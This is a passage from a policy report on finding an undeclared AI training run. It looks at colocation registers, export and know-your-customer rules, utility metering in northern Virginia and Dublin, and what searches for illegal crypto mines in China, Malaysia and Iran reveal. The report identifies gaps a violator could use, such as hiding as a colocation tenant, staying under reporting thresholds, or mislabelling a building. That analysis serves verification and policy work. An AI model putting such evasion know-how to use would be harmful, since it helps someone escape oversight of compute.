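Operators had much less trouble reporting energy use. Across all types of data center, 96.3% of the entries for yearly IT energy use were valid, meaning that the operator had entered a figure, whether or not anyone had confirmed it. Operators who lacked the data may not have reported at all. Still, most of those who reported could apparently say how much electricity the servers used, including many landlords who could not say how much computing those servers could do.

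Even complete reports would not reveal a hidden tenant. The register collects totals for each data center, so one tenant's servers are counted only as part of the figure for the whole building. It records the names of the owner and operator but not those of the tenants. A regulator would have to ask the landlord for figures on each large tenant, which is more intrusive than the request many operators already struggled to meet.

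### Know-your-customer rules

American proposals to make computing companies identify their customers have focused on cloud services. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* describes a January 2024 proposal covering American companies that rent out computing ("infrastructure as a service", or IaaS) and their foreign resellers. The companies and resellers would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer and tell the government when one trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

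The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* defines a customer as someone who contracts with an IaaS provider for an account. The rule would probably not cover a landlord that sells only space, power and cooling. It would cover an American neocloud that rents out chips in the landlord's building, but would not require the neocloud to verify American customers.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required the reports on AI training. It also required companies to report computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second. One site in the example has a peak speed of about 3.9 × 10^18 operations per second, or 4% of that threshold.

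Another programme offers data centers an incentive to disclose their customers. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that data center operators could apply for approval to receive advanced American chips more quickly. Applicants might have to give the Commerce Department detailed information about their customers, and the host country would have to give security assurances. An operator that wanted to hide its customers would have no reason to apply.

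### The 10-megawatt warning signs

In May 2025, the Commerce Department published guidance for companies that export advanced chips. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* lists the guidance's main recommendations for checking a data center. The exporter should get a written statement from the data center that the end user may operate there and that the building can support the servers. The exporter should also visit the site or send an independent auditor, and check whether the data center has the infrastructure to run more than 10 megawatts of servers containing these chips.

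This guidance is more relevant to colocation because the landlord has to confirm in writing who will use the space. But it applies to exports, so it would not cover a sale to a tenant in northern Virginia. The 10-megawatt figure is also twice the IT load of one example site.

WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) treats it as a warning sign for exporters if a customer that rents out computing cannot confirm that its own customers are headquartered outside China. A colocation operator that leases space to a neocloud would often lack this information about the neocloud's customers.

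A policy statement from the same month covers how chips are used after delivery. According to Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, an export to a data center company may need a licence if the chips will train AI models for a party headquartered in China. A foreign company that trains models contrary to American security interests may face trade restrictions even if it has broken no export rule.

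### Export rules in 2026

The Commerce Department said in 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of limits on chip exports. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the government has still applied many of the rule's know-your-customer conditions through individual agreements, which cover particular countries or exports. A foreign data center may therefore have to check its customers under the terms of a deal, even if no general law requires it.

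The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security now considers exports of certain chips to China and Macau case by case, under its January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* says that the exporter must certify that the recipient has adequate security and know-your-customer procedures. The rule's limits apply to the performance of each chip, not the power of the site, and the H100 falls below them.

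Guidance from May 31, 2026, confirms that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the chips go to another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* advises exporters to establish who owns the customer before shipping. But Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* notes that, for now, data centers don't have to stop using chips they already have, even if those chips were exported without a valid licence. The ownership check therefore does little about chips already in a tenant's racks.

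The next table compares these measures with the others that come closest to colocation.

| Measure | Who has the duty | Minimum size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American cloud proposal, 2024 | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | None for identity checks on foreign customers |
| Commerce guidance, May 2025 | Chip exporters | 10 MW for the check on infrastructure |
| China licensing rule, January 2026 | Chip exporters | None for the site |
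| Headquarters guidance, May 2026 | Chip exporters | None for the site |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Chip exporters | About 750 H100s in total |
| EU register | Data center operators, including landlords | 500 kW of installed IT power |
| Planned British cybersecurity law | Colocation operators | 1 MW of rated IT load |

The two measures that apply directly to landlords are European, and neither is designed to identify an AI tenant. None of the American measures in the table would require a U.S. landlord to report a domestic customer that drew 5 megawatts.

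### A duty to report large, steady loads

A regulator could close this gap by requiring landlords to report any tenant with a large, dense and steady load. This would extend Heim and colleagues' argument beyond cloud providers. The regulator would ask the landlord who was using the power and what equipment the tenant had, instead of trying to identify the tenant from outside the building.

A rule based on power density would miss sparsely filled racks of H100s. A better trigger would be one customer's total load, perhaps 1 megawatt averaged over a month, with density and steadiness as additional information. A 5-megawatt tenant would exceed that threshold however it arranged its servers. The rule would also have to add up the load in space leased by related companies, since a tenant could otherwise divide its load among several contracts.

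A 1-megawatt threshold would exclude nearly all retail customers, which would keep the burden low. Wholesale landlords already meter large tenants, so most of the extra cost would come from preparing reports and answering questions. A much lower threshold would reach landlords who don't measure each tenant's power separately and would have to install meters.

The number of reports would depend on whether the rule included a condition on rack density. Britain has about 182 colocation sites above 1 megawatt. If 24% of them had racks of 30 kilowatts or more, as in the Uptime Institute's survey, a rule with that condition would cover at most about 44 sites. Many of those would have only a few dense racks, totaling less than a megawatt, so a regulator could plausibly visit the rest. Without the density condition, the reports would also include cloud companies and banks with ordinary servers, because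 their loads can be large and steady too.

Penalties could lead landlords to report more innocent tenants. A landlord that is fined for missing a hidden site, but not for reporting an innocent tenant, will report whenever it is unsure. Banks have the same incentive, and American financial companies file more than four million reports of suspicious activity a year. A clear numerical threshold would limit over-reporting better than asking landlords to decide which tenants seem suspicious.

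Landlords may also avoid asking too many questions for fear of losing a tenant, since five megawatts of wholesale space brings in very roughly $10 million a year in rent. Heim and colleagues recommend spot checks on compute providers and possibly licensing them. Both measures could apply to landlords, and the regulator could compare each landlord's reports with the building's utility bill.

Privacy law may be less of an obstacle than confidentiality. Heim and colleagues point out that the EU's data protection law mainly protects individuals and puts fewer limits on information about companies. But a tenant's power record can show when its business is growing or how busy its servers are, which competitors would like to know. Some tenants are government agencies. A country might accept reports to its own regulator but refuse to show them to a foreign treaty inspector.

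Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep most records themselves and disclose them only when the law requires it or they suspect a violation. A landlord could similarly report only the tenant's name, location and average load, while keeping detailed meter readings and access logs for a year. An inspector with a lead could then request the records for one hall. This would protect innocent tenants better than sending everything to the regulator, but it would make coordinated power dips across sites harder to find.

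### Buildings their users own

A duty on landlords does not cover a company or state that owns its building. Enterprise data centers made up 29% of the sites that reported to the European register and are probably a larger share of all data centers. Heim and colleagues recognise a similar problem with AI developers that run their own data centers, where the provider has no reason to report the developer because the two are the same company. They suggest whistleblower programmes and direct inspections for these cases.

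However, a violator that avoided landlords would lose the cover of a shared building. At a site it owned, the utility's meter would record little except the training load, so comparing power with floor area would be useful again. Landlords' records are therefore most useful in shared buildings, where outside measurements work worst. They help a domestic regulator more than a treaty verifier, because a state that broke the treaty could own the buildings and withhold the utility records too.

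## A few megawatts inside northern Virginia

Northern Virginia, the suburbs west and south of Washington, DC, has more data center capacity than any other market in the world. A hidden training site there would have hundreds of neighbours with flat loads, large cooling units and few visitors. Someone who saw only the region's electricity totals could not notice another 5 megawatts. But the local utilities meter each large customer separately, and Virginia's officials know an unusual amount about data centers, so how hard the site would be to find depends on whose records the verifier can see.

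### The size of the market

In 2024, Virginia had about 150 data center sites with some 340 buildings, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission. Together they needed about 5,050 megawatts, an average of 34 per site or 15 per building. The smallest sites need about 1 megawatt and some campuses need 200 or more, so one site from the 26-site example would be small but not unusual. Loudoun County has about half of the state's data center industry.

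The load has grown quickly since then. According to preliminary figures from Dominion Energy, the state's largest electric utility, the maximum load of data centers was 4,248 megawatts in Loudoun and 2,186 megawatts in neighbouring Prince William County (Wharton, 2026, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*). The two peaks may have come at different times, so the combined peak is at most 6,434 megawatts.

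*Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025) gives a lower figure of 4.2 gigawatts for 2025 because it counts only customers who buy power directly from Dominion. That is still nine times the 2013 level. Cooperatives supply many of the other data centers. *Rapid Growth of Large Data Center Loads* (Jones, 2024) reports that the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative alone supplied more than 50 data centers drawing about 900 megawatts in 2024.

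Counts of data centers vary because sources count different things. Piedmont Environmental Council's *Data Centers in Loudoun* cites a county study that found 162 data centers with building permits in 2023, while *Powerless* (2026), a student thesis, puts the number in operation at 200. Prince William County's database lists 55, with 75 more planned or under construction, according to NOTUS's *How Northern Virginia Became ‘Data Center Alley’*. Utility Dive reports that Dominion's chief executive said in late 2025 that the company had connected 450. JLARC's 150 sites and Dominion's 450 data centers are compatible if most sites have several buildings.

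EIA reports that electricity sales to commercial customers in Virginia rose by nearly 30 million megawatt-hours between 2019 and 2025. Spread over a year, that is:

30,000,000 megawatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 3,400 megawatts

5 megawatts ÷ 3,400 megawatts ≈ 0.15%

Commercial sales also include shops and offices, but data centers explain most of the increase. Demand from Dominion's data center customers rose by about 2,700 megawatts over the same six years, according to Blackwell. At his industry load factor of 90%, that is an average of nearly 2,500 megawatts, not counting the cooperatives. By EIA's figures, Virginia's commercial load has grown by 5 megawatts about every three days.

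### Region, substation and customer

Dominion's transmission zone, which covers most of Virginia and part of North Carolina, reached a record peak of 25,192 megawatts on July 3, 2026. One example site would add 6.5 megawatts at the meter, or 0.03%. Forecasts of the next day's demand are commonly off by 1% or more, which at that peak is at least 250 megawatts, more than the 169 megawatts that all 26 sites in the run would draw together. A slightly hotter afternoon would change demand by far more than one site would.

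Totals for data centers alone are also too imprecise to reveal a site of a few megawatts. Blackwell gives two figures for the 2024 demand of the same group of customers, 3,584 and 3,514 megawatts, without explaining why they differ. The 70-megawatt difference is more than ten example sites would use.

The site may be visible at a substation, which lowers the voltage for a neighbourhood or a few very large customers. *Load Profiles* (Sliwa, 2024) reports that average load was about 50% of peak at a conventional substation and about 94% at one that mainly supplied data centers. Suppose the first peaks at 50 megawatts and the second at 100, and a training site adds a steady 6 megawatts to each. At the conventional substation, the average rises from 50% to 55% of the peak. If its load used to fall to 15 megawatts at night, it now falls only to 21, and an engineer would probably want to know why.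 At the other substation, the ratio stays at 94%, and the increase looks like an existing data center switching on more servers.

The site's own meter measures only that site's demand. Dominion bases its forecasts on more than 11 years of metered data from its data center customers. It had only 54 of these customers in September 2025, and seven of them accounted for 72% of the demand. The other 47 used about 1,180 megawatts in total, an average of 25 each, so an owner with a single 5-megawatt site would be one of the smaller customers in a small group.

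| Where the verifier measures | Peak load | Share from one example site (6.5 MW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominion's transmission zone | 25,192 MW | 0.03% |
| Loudoun's data centers | 4,248 MW | 0.15% |
| Data center substation (illustrative) | 100 MW | 6.5% |
| Conventional substation (illustrative) | 50 MW | 13% |
| The site's own meter | 6.5 MW | 100% |

In a data center hub like northern Virginia, an outsider who sees only total electricity use can't pick out a site of a few megawatts. The utility that bills the site can, unless the site is a tenant in a colocation building, where only the landlord meters each tenant's load separately.

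The utility could not tell that anything was wrong even from a perfect reading of a customer's power use, because a load factor near 90% is average for data centers, though unusual among commercial buildings. A customer also would not attract attention by using less power than it had contracted for. Dominion's data center customers had agreements for about 8,100 megawatts in 2024 and used less than half.

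How fast a load grows may be more informative. Blackwell says that cloud companies usually take three to five years to reach full load and colocation companies five to seven, while crypto miners take about one. A training site that reached full power within weeks would be unusual even in Loudoun, unless it belonged to a customer already adding halls every month.

### The load loss of July 2024

The best public evidence of what a utility can see in northern Virginia comes from an accident on the grid. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's automatic controls tried three times from each end to restore it, causing six voltage dips for nearby customers in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds. The grid then lost about 1,500 megawatts of load.

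The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated the loss. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* attributes all of it to data centers. Their own controls had moved their equipment to batteries and generators, without the utility disconnecting anyone.

Investigators could break the total down by load point. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that about 60 individual load points at 25 to 30 substations each lost between 2 and 85 megawatts. The smallest of these losses is well below the 6.5 megawatts of an example training site, so a site that size would have been large enough to appear in the breakdown if it had dropped off with the others. However, a load point is a place on the network and may serve several tenants. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) puts the number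 of data centers at about 70.

About 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. NERC could not tell why from the electrical records and learned the reason by talking to the owners. Many data centers count voltage disturbances, and after three within a minute they switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. Investigators with good meter data knew where the load was, how large it was and when it disconnected, but they had to ask what the equipment was doing. A verifier with the same data would also have to ask whether the servers were training a model.

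A utility might still use such faults to help identify what a customer does when that is in doubt. When the voltage dips, batteries in an ordinary data center take over the load almost instantly. Crypto miners typically have no batteries or backup generators, according to CIGRE US National Committee (2025), a body of power engineers. If the whole load of a supposed warehouse left the grid during a dip and returned smoothly a moment later, computing would be a likely explanation. Nobody appears to have tested this as a way to find data centers. NERC mentions similar losses from oil and gas equipment, and a site with a different backup system would respond differently. In Loudoun, the test would mostly pick out data centers that are already known.

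### The reliability alerts of 2026

Another 1,800 megawatts dropped off the grid in February 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. The largest event so far came on July 22, 2026, when a conductor pulled loose from a 230-kilovolt line and about 3,800 megawatts of data center load moved to backup power. Engineers could again distinguish the behaviour of individual sites. Dominion found that one data center had fed power back into the fault three times.

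Readings in Wharton imply a total load loss of 3,779 megawatts across the whole regional grid, 3,869 in Dominion's zone, or 4,069 if one adds the two steps in which the load fell. The highest figure exceeds the lowest by 290 megawatts, considerably more than the 26-site run would draw.

Between these last two events, on May 4, 2026, NERC issued an alert at its highest level. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to sudden load losses and large oscillations that develop within seconds, too fast for operators to respond. Several of NERC's recommended measures would be useful to a verifier. In *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), NERC asks grid planners to identify each facility's use, with AI training, inference, crypto mining and traditional computing as separate categories.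 It also asks them to treat a change of use, such as from crypto mining to AI training, as a possible reason for new grid studies.

The alert also recommends recorders that run continuously at data centers and take more detailed measurements during a disturbance. These recorders commonly take about 30 readings a second, while the simulated test for the rhythm of AI training needed only two a second. If utilities installed them at each customer's connection, they would have instruments fast enough to look for that rhythm, without any treaty or AI law.

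Two limits make this less useful for small sites. First, grid companies had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress, but NERC cannot penalise them for ignoring its recommendations. Second, NERC is mainly concerned with large loads. In May it proposed to register computing sites of 20 megawatts or more, but by August the draft threshold had risen to 50 megawatts, nearly eight times the load of one example site. All 26 sites together would exceed that, but the draft applies the threshold to each site, not to a group of distant sites working on the same task. NERC was due to file its first standards for these loads with federal regulators by the end of December 2026.

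Utilities know much less about what a data center does with its power than about how much it draws. Maksimov notes in *Information Is Power* that operators tell the utility their peak demand when they apply for a connection, but that no standard rule requires them to report how the load behaves or how much of it goes to training and to inference. EIA's voluntary pilot survey, which includes in-person interviews in northern Virginia, may fill part of this gap for the companies that agree to take part.

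### What the hub conceals

Dividing power by floor area is much less helpful here than among hospitals and offices, where it would expose a training site. JLARC's totals of 5,050 megawatts and 63 million square feet work out at about 0.86 kilowatts per square metre, roughly what one would expect from a data center. A densely packed training building might be well above that average, but so would any other new building full of AI servers.

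Deliveries of servers are routine too. Data center companies invested more than $24 billion in Virginia in the 2023 financial year, and JLARC finds that about 68% of such spending goes on computing and mechanical equipment, which implies about $16 billion that year. The 3,850 H100s at an example site would cost about $96 million at Rahman's price, or 0.6% of that amount. A few trucks carrying AI servers would not stand out at a Loudoun data center, though they would at most warehouses.

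The updates exchanged between sites would also travel among a great deal of other traffic. Northern Virginia has an unusually large number of fibre links and tenants that use them. Dominion's engineers say that its data centers process 70% of the world's internet traffic, but the source of this often-repeated figure is hard to trace. A verifier would learn as little from the region's total traffic as from its total electricity use.

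### Records and scarce power

The same concentration has given officials practice in finding data centers. JLARC's staff mapped the state's sites using county property records and environmental permits for backup generators, which nearly every data center has. The map includes sites that need only about 1 megawatt. A domestic regulator could therefore use such records, without electricity bills, to list declared data centers far smaller than an example site.

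JLARC warns that the generator capacities in the permits exceed a site's current load because they reflect its planned final size and include spare machines. A permit for 15 megawatts of generators might belong to a site that draws 5. The map would also omit a computing site that had no generators and whose owner had told the county it was something else.

Tax records are another check, since Virginia exempts data centers and their tenants from sales tax on servers. About 90% of the industry claims the exemption, and companies that claim it report their investment and employment to the state. An owner who wanted to avoid those reports would have to pay sales tax on the servers.

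Counties tax servers, so they have a financial reason to find them. Central Pines Regional Council cites an estimate that Loudoun would collect $895 million in property taxes from data centers in the 2025 fiscal year, close to the county's entire projected operating budget of $940 million. An assessor who found $96 million of undeclared chips would want to tax them even if no AI agreement existed.

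Power is also scarce. Dominion typically takes four to seven years to connect a data center, from first request to connected meter. In February, JoJack (2026) reported requests for about 70 gigawatts, nearly three times the utility's record peak at the time. By the middle of the year, Dominion had 53.8 gigawatts under contract (Tucker 2026, *Dominion Pockets Profits During Proposed Sale*). Loudoun County also stopped approving data centers automatically in March 2025, and each new one now needs a special exception.

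These obstacles mostly affect large new buildings. Dominion's public planning documents, such as its *Submission of Supplemental Projects for Inclusion in the Local Plan* (2026), list the substation, county and load of customers that need a new connection to the transmission network. A 5-megawatt site could often use an existing distribution line, so it would not appear in these documents. Renting space in an existing data center would require neither a new connection nor a zoning hearing. Scarcity would still help the verifier a little in that case, because other customers would be competing for the same 5 megawatts and the landlord would know who had them.

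Northern Virginia would help a violator hide mainly from outsiders, such as an analyst with satellite images or a foreign inspector with published statistics. Most of the disadvantages of hiding there depend on records that a domestic regulator can demand. Those records would give the regulator a good list of computing sites and their owners, but the regulator would still have to find out which sites were training a model.

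### The same load in a rural county

JLARC notes that a Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 megawatts. One example site would therefore use as much power as a town of 6,500. A rural distribution line often carries no more than about 10 megawatts, so the utility might have to install a larger transformer or rebuild part of the line to serve the site. The workers who did this would remember it.

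The site's power use would also have fewer possible explanations in a rural district. The district might have a sawmill, a food plant, a quarry and a hospital with loads of several megawatts, and local officials could probably name all of them. A facility with a flat load, no product and few workers would stand out in the utility's records, and a row of industrial cooling units beside a small building would stand out in a satellite image. A foreign verifier without access to meter data would be much more likely to find the site there than in Loudoun.

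On the other hand, fewer people would be looking in a county with no data centers. The county has no database of them, and its building inspector may never have seen one. The utility may have no equivalent of Dominion's data center team. An odd load could go unnoticed in its billing records for years if the customer paid on time, though it would be easy to find once someone asked for a list of every load above 2 megawatts.

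Rural training sites may also become less unusual. JLARC expects that remote areas could compete for AI training in particular, since training does not need to be close to users. If these areas attract more legitimate training sites, a verifier can infer less from finding one there.

### Dublin's metered total

Dublin is another large hub, and Ireland's Central Statistics Office publishes how much electricity the country's data centers use, based on meter readings. In recent years they have used about a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity, or very roughly 800 megawatts on average. One example site would equal about 0.8% of that load, and all 26 would equal about 21%, compared with less than 3% of the data center load in northern Virginia. A whole dispersed run would therefore be difficult to miss in the Irish total if the office counted the run's sites as data centers.

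The Irish grid has had load losses like Virginia's, but smaller. The CIGRE US National Committee lists three, and the largest removed 321 megawatts of demand, a substantial part of Ireland's data center load.

The European register lists only 15% of Ireland's estimated data centers, so it would be of little use to a verifier. Ireland's statistics office gets much closer to the full load because it uses meter readings rather than forms filled in by operators. But it has to know which meters belong to data centers. If the owner of a hidden site had registered the building as a cold store, the office would count its 6.5 megawatts as cold storage.

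## What undeclared crypto mining shows about hidden loads

No government is known to have searched for a hidden AI training run, but several have searched for hidden cryptocurrency mines, which are also rooms full of computers running day and night. Bitcoin miners compete to guess a number that completes the next block of transactions, and the winner receives new bitcoins. The network's hashrate is the total number of guesses it makes per second, measured in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second. Anyone can estimate the worldwide hashrate from how quickly new blocks appear and how hard the number currently is to guess, but it is much harder to work out which countries the machines are in.

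### China's zero

China had more than 75% of the world's hashrate in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021, according to Cambridge University figures quoted by Fortune (2021). The government banned mining that June. Industry analysts estimated that more than 70% of China's mining capacity went offline in a single week. In October, Cambridge published its next estimate, which put China's share for July and August at zero. Mathis (2021), in *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner*, wrote that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining there.

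Seven months later, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) put China's share back at 22.3% in September 2021 and 21.1% in January 2022. On these figures, Chinese mining went from zero to 30 EH/s in one month. The centre doubts this, because finding or building hidden sites on that scale takes longer. It thinks many miners probably kept mining after the ban while hiding their location, and became less careful about hiding it once the initial shock had passed.

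The centre's figures support this explanation. The United States had 42.7 EH/s in August, or 35.4% of the total, so the whole network ran at about 121 EH/s. China's 30.5 EH/s in September was 22.3% of the total, so the network had grown to about 137 EH/s. That is an increase of only 16 EH/s, while China's reported figure rose by 30. Unless mining in the rest of the world shrank that month, more than 14 EH/s of China's apparent increase must already have been running in August and counted under other countries.

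The error comes from how the centre locates miners. Most miners join a pool, a group that shares work and rewards, and the pool can see each member's internet address. According to the centre's published methodology, three or four pools sent it their members' total hashrate by country. These pools had 32–38% of the world's hashrate, and most of them had started in China, so they may not have been representative. The method also assigns miners who connect through another country to that country. Germany and Ireland appeared to have 3.1% and 2.0% of the world's hashrate, although the centre knew of no significant mining in either.

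The centre believes such distortions are usually moderate, because a detour slows the connection and costs the miner money, but it makes an exception for sudden shocks such as a ban. A verifier should therefore be wary of a sharp fall in reported activity just after an agreement takes effect, when the people being measured have the strongest reason to change what they report.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

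Cambridge's country figures end in January 2022. The most regular estimates since then come from Hashrate Index, which belongs to the mining services company Luxor. Hashrate Index combines pool data with data on mining machine sales and the use of particular firmware, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). The latest figures are in Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026).

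| Date | China's share of world hashrate | China's hashrate | Estimate by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–August 2021 | 0% | 0 EH/s | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 40 EH/s | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
| January 2026 | 11.7% | 125 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | Hashrate Index |

The two series use different methods, so the apparent fall in share from one to the other may not be real. Philpot attributes part of the recent decline to enforcement in Xinjiang, a thinly populated region in China's far west, but operators everywhere were shutting down old machines because bitcoin prices were low.

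Five years after the ban, China appears to be running a mining load of roughly 1,500 to 3,100 megawatts. The *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2025) surveyed 49 companies with 268 EH/s of hashrate and 7.3 gigawatts of capacity, or 27 megawatts per EH/s. At that ratio, China's 115 EH/s would need about 3,100 megawatts. Newer machines use less power per EH/s. At the lowest ratio in recent reports, 13 megawatts per EH/s, China's load would be about 1,500 megawatts, which is still about nine times the 169 megawatts of the 26-site example run.

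Outsiders have trouble measuring even large changes in undeclared mining. In December 2025, *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) reported that inspections ordered by the central government had taken up to 100 EH/s offline. *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) compared mining pools' figures and found that two pools serving mainly North America had lost about 200 EH/s at the same time, because a cold snap had led American miners to cut their power use. Most pools recovered within days. One pool of Chinese origin stayed about 20 EH/s down, which TheEnergyMag considers closer to the lasting effect in Xinjiang. Some mines may also have switched off for the inspections and restarted afterwards, which would leave no lasting fall in the pool data.

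The two estimates differ by 80 EH/s, or at least 1,000 megawatts, even though the industry's total output is public. The difference is six times the power of the whole example run.

Power data also contributed little to identifying Xinjiang as a likely location. TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) had no regional breakdown for China and relied on people in the supply chain, who described brokers shipping large batches of machines to Xinjiang. People who want to track AI chips hope to collect this kind of evidence systematically.

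### Malaysia

Malaysia has a better record of individual sites. Its energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that 13,827 premises had illegally used electricity to mine cryptocurrency between 2020 and August 2025 (Malay Mail, *Energy Ministry*, 2025). The national utility, Tenaga Nasional, lost 4.57 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion.

The average loss was about 330,000 ringgit per site. At very roughly half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, that would pay for a load of 75 kilowatts running for a year, or about 300 kilowatts if the site was caught after three months. Either way, these mines were far smaller than a 5-megawatt training site. Coinlive's *Malaysia Loses Over RM4.57 Billion (US$1.1 Billion) To Illegal Crypto Mining Operations* describes the usual premises as rented shops, warehouses and houses with few visitors.

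At the same price, the stolen power averages about 180 megawatts over the whole period. That is close to the 169 megawatts of the example run, but it came from nearly 14,000 buildings instead of 26.

Much of the search consisted of looking for electricity theft. A utility can compare the power that flows through a local transformer with the total on its customers' meters. If the transformer delivers an average of 400 kilowatts and the meters add up to 280, someone is probably stealing most of the other 120, since normal losses are only a few percent. The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025) reports that Tenaga Nasional uses smart-meter monitoring and an internal database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises. The database would help investigators if the same people rented another building. The police, energy regulators and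 anti-corruption officials have joined the raids, according to DW.

### Iran

Iran's subsidised electricity makes crypto mining unusually profitable. The government licenses some mines and has spent years closing the rest. In May 2021, Fortune (2021) reported that 85% of the country's mining was unlicensed and that the government had enlisted informants to find machines in places such as homes and mosques.

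Iran's state electricity company, Tavanir, has published enough counts to estimate the typical size of an illegal mine. In January 2021, authorities closed 1,620 illegal mines that together used 250 megawatts, or about 150 kilowatts each, according to Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000*. Forkast reports another count of 5,380 illegal mines and 216,758 pieces of hardware, or about 40 per mine. By March 2025, Tavanir had seized more than 240,000 machines in three years, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* (2025). Together they drew about 800 megawatts, or 3.3 kilowatts each, so a mine with 40 such machines would draw about 130 kilowatts.

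| Group | Sites | Average load per site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illegal mines found in Malaysia | 13,827 | Roughly 75–300 kW |
| Illegal mines closed in Iran, January 2021 | 1,620 | 150 kW |
| Illegal mines in Tavanir's other count | 5,380 | About 130 kW |
| Licensed mines in Iran, 2021 | 50 | 4.2 MW |
| Example training run | 26 | 6.5 MW |

The example sites are similar in size to Iran's licensed mines, which nobody had to search for. The figures don't prove that larger sites can't stay hidden. Illegal miners may have avoided large sites because they are easier to find, or the owners of large illegal mines may have had enough influence to escape inspection.

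### What a paying customer leaves out

The transformer comparison, the method that suits Malaysia's problem best, detects stolen electricity by finding a discrepancy. A training site that pays its bills would have all 6.5 megawatts metered, so there would be no discrepancy to find. The method would therefore be useless against the example run unless the owner stole electricity to save money. That seems unlikely, because at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour all 26 sites would use about $40 million of electricity in 100 days, compared with $2.5 billion for the chips.

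Some of the Iranian cases are more relevant. Blockworks describes miners using mosques, schools and local businesses, partly to get subsidised or free power and partly to hide the mining. A mosque that draws 150 kilowatts day and night has an unusual billing record, whether or not it pays for the power. Finding it means comparing its load with the building's stated use, as a verifier would do for a supposed warehouse that draws 6 megawatts.

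Informants and careless owners have exposed crypto mines, and they could also expose AI training sites, even ones that don't steal electricity. TheEnergyMag suggests that local officials tolerated remote mines in Xinjiang until some operators boasted about them on Chinese social media, which may have prompted the inspections. The staff of a secret training project would probably be more discreet, but there would also be many of them.

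### Cheap machines that work alone

Mining is much easier than training to divide among thousands of small premises. Each mining machine makes its guesses independently, exchanges very little data with a pool, and loses only time when the connection or power fails. Chips that train a model have to keep exchanging updates, so a violator could not simply scatter 100,000 H100s among shops and houses as miners do with their machines. The difference is smaller when the work is divided among whole sites, because the participants in Covenant-72B trained over ordinary internet connections.

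The hardware also costs far less. The Cambridge report prices a modern mining machine at $6,318, and its figures imply a draw of about 3.5 kilowatts. Compare that with an H100 at Rahman's price of $25,000 and 1.3 kilowatts:

Mining: $6,318 ÷ 3.5 kilowatts ≈ $1.8 million per megawatt

Training: $25,000 ÷ 1.3 kilowatts ≈ $19 million per megawatt

Five megawatts of mining machines would cost about $9 million, compared with $96 million for the chips at one example AI site. Mining buildings also cost less. Frances (2026), in *Bitcoin News Today*, cites estimates of $0.7–1 million per megawatt for mining infrastructure and $8–15 million for AI.

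A miner who loses 40 machines in a raid loses about $250,000 and can buy replacements on the open market, so miners can treat seizures as a business cost. AI chips are much harder to replace, so tracing purchases should be more useful for finding training sites than it has been for finding mining sites. But an owner with $96 million of chips in one building also has much more reason to pay for secrecy, and a state doesn't need the site to make a profit.

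### How hard the authorities looked

China's remaining crypto mines do not prove that even a powerful state cannot find hidden computing, though they are often cited as proof. Hashrate Index calls the mines partly "semi-tolerated", and if local officials knew about a mine and left it alone, its survival is not evidence that it was hard to find. A government that thought hidden computing threatened its security might also search much harder than one enforcing a ban on mining.

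Venezuela is closer to the case that worries treaty negotiators. It reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet Philpot estimates that its hashrate rose from 5 to 6 EH/s in the following quarter's figures. He cites a researcher who says the state runs most of the country's mines, while the crackdown targets private miners on the residential grid. An inspector relying on Venezuela's own enforcement records would see raids and seizures but miss most of the mining.

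### Mines that nobody found

To judge a search, a verifier needs to know how many mines stayed open as well as how many were closed, and estimates of the number still open vary enormously. bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025) reports estimates that three times as many machines as Tavanir had seized were still running, which would mean authorities had found a quarter of the total.

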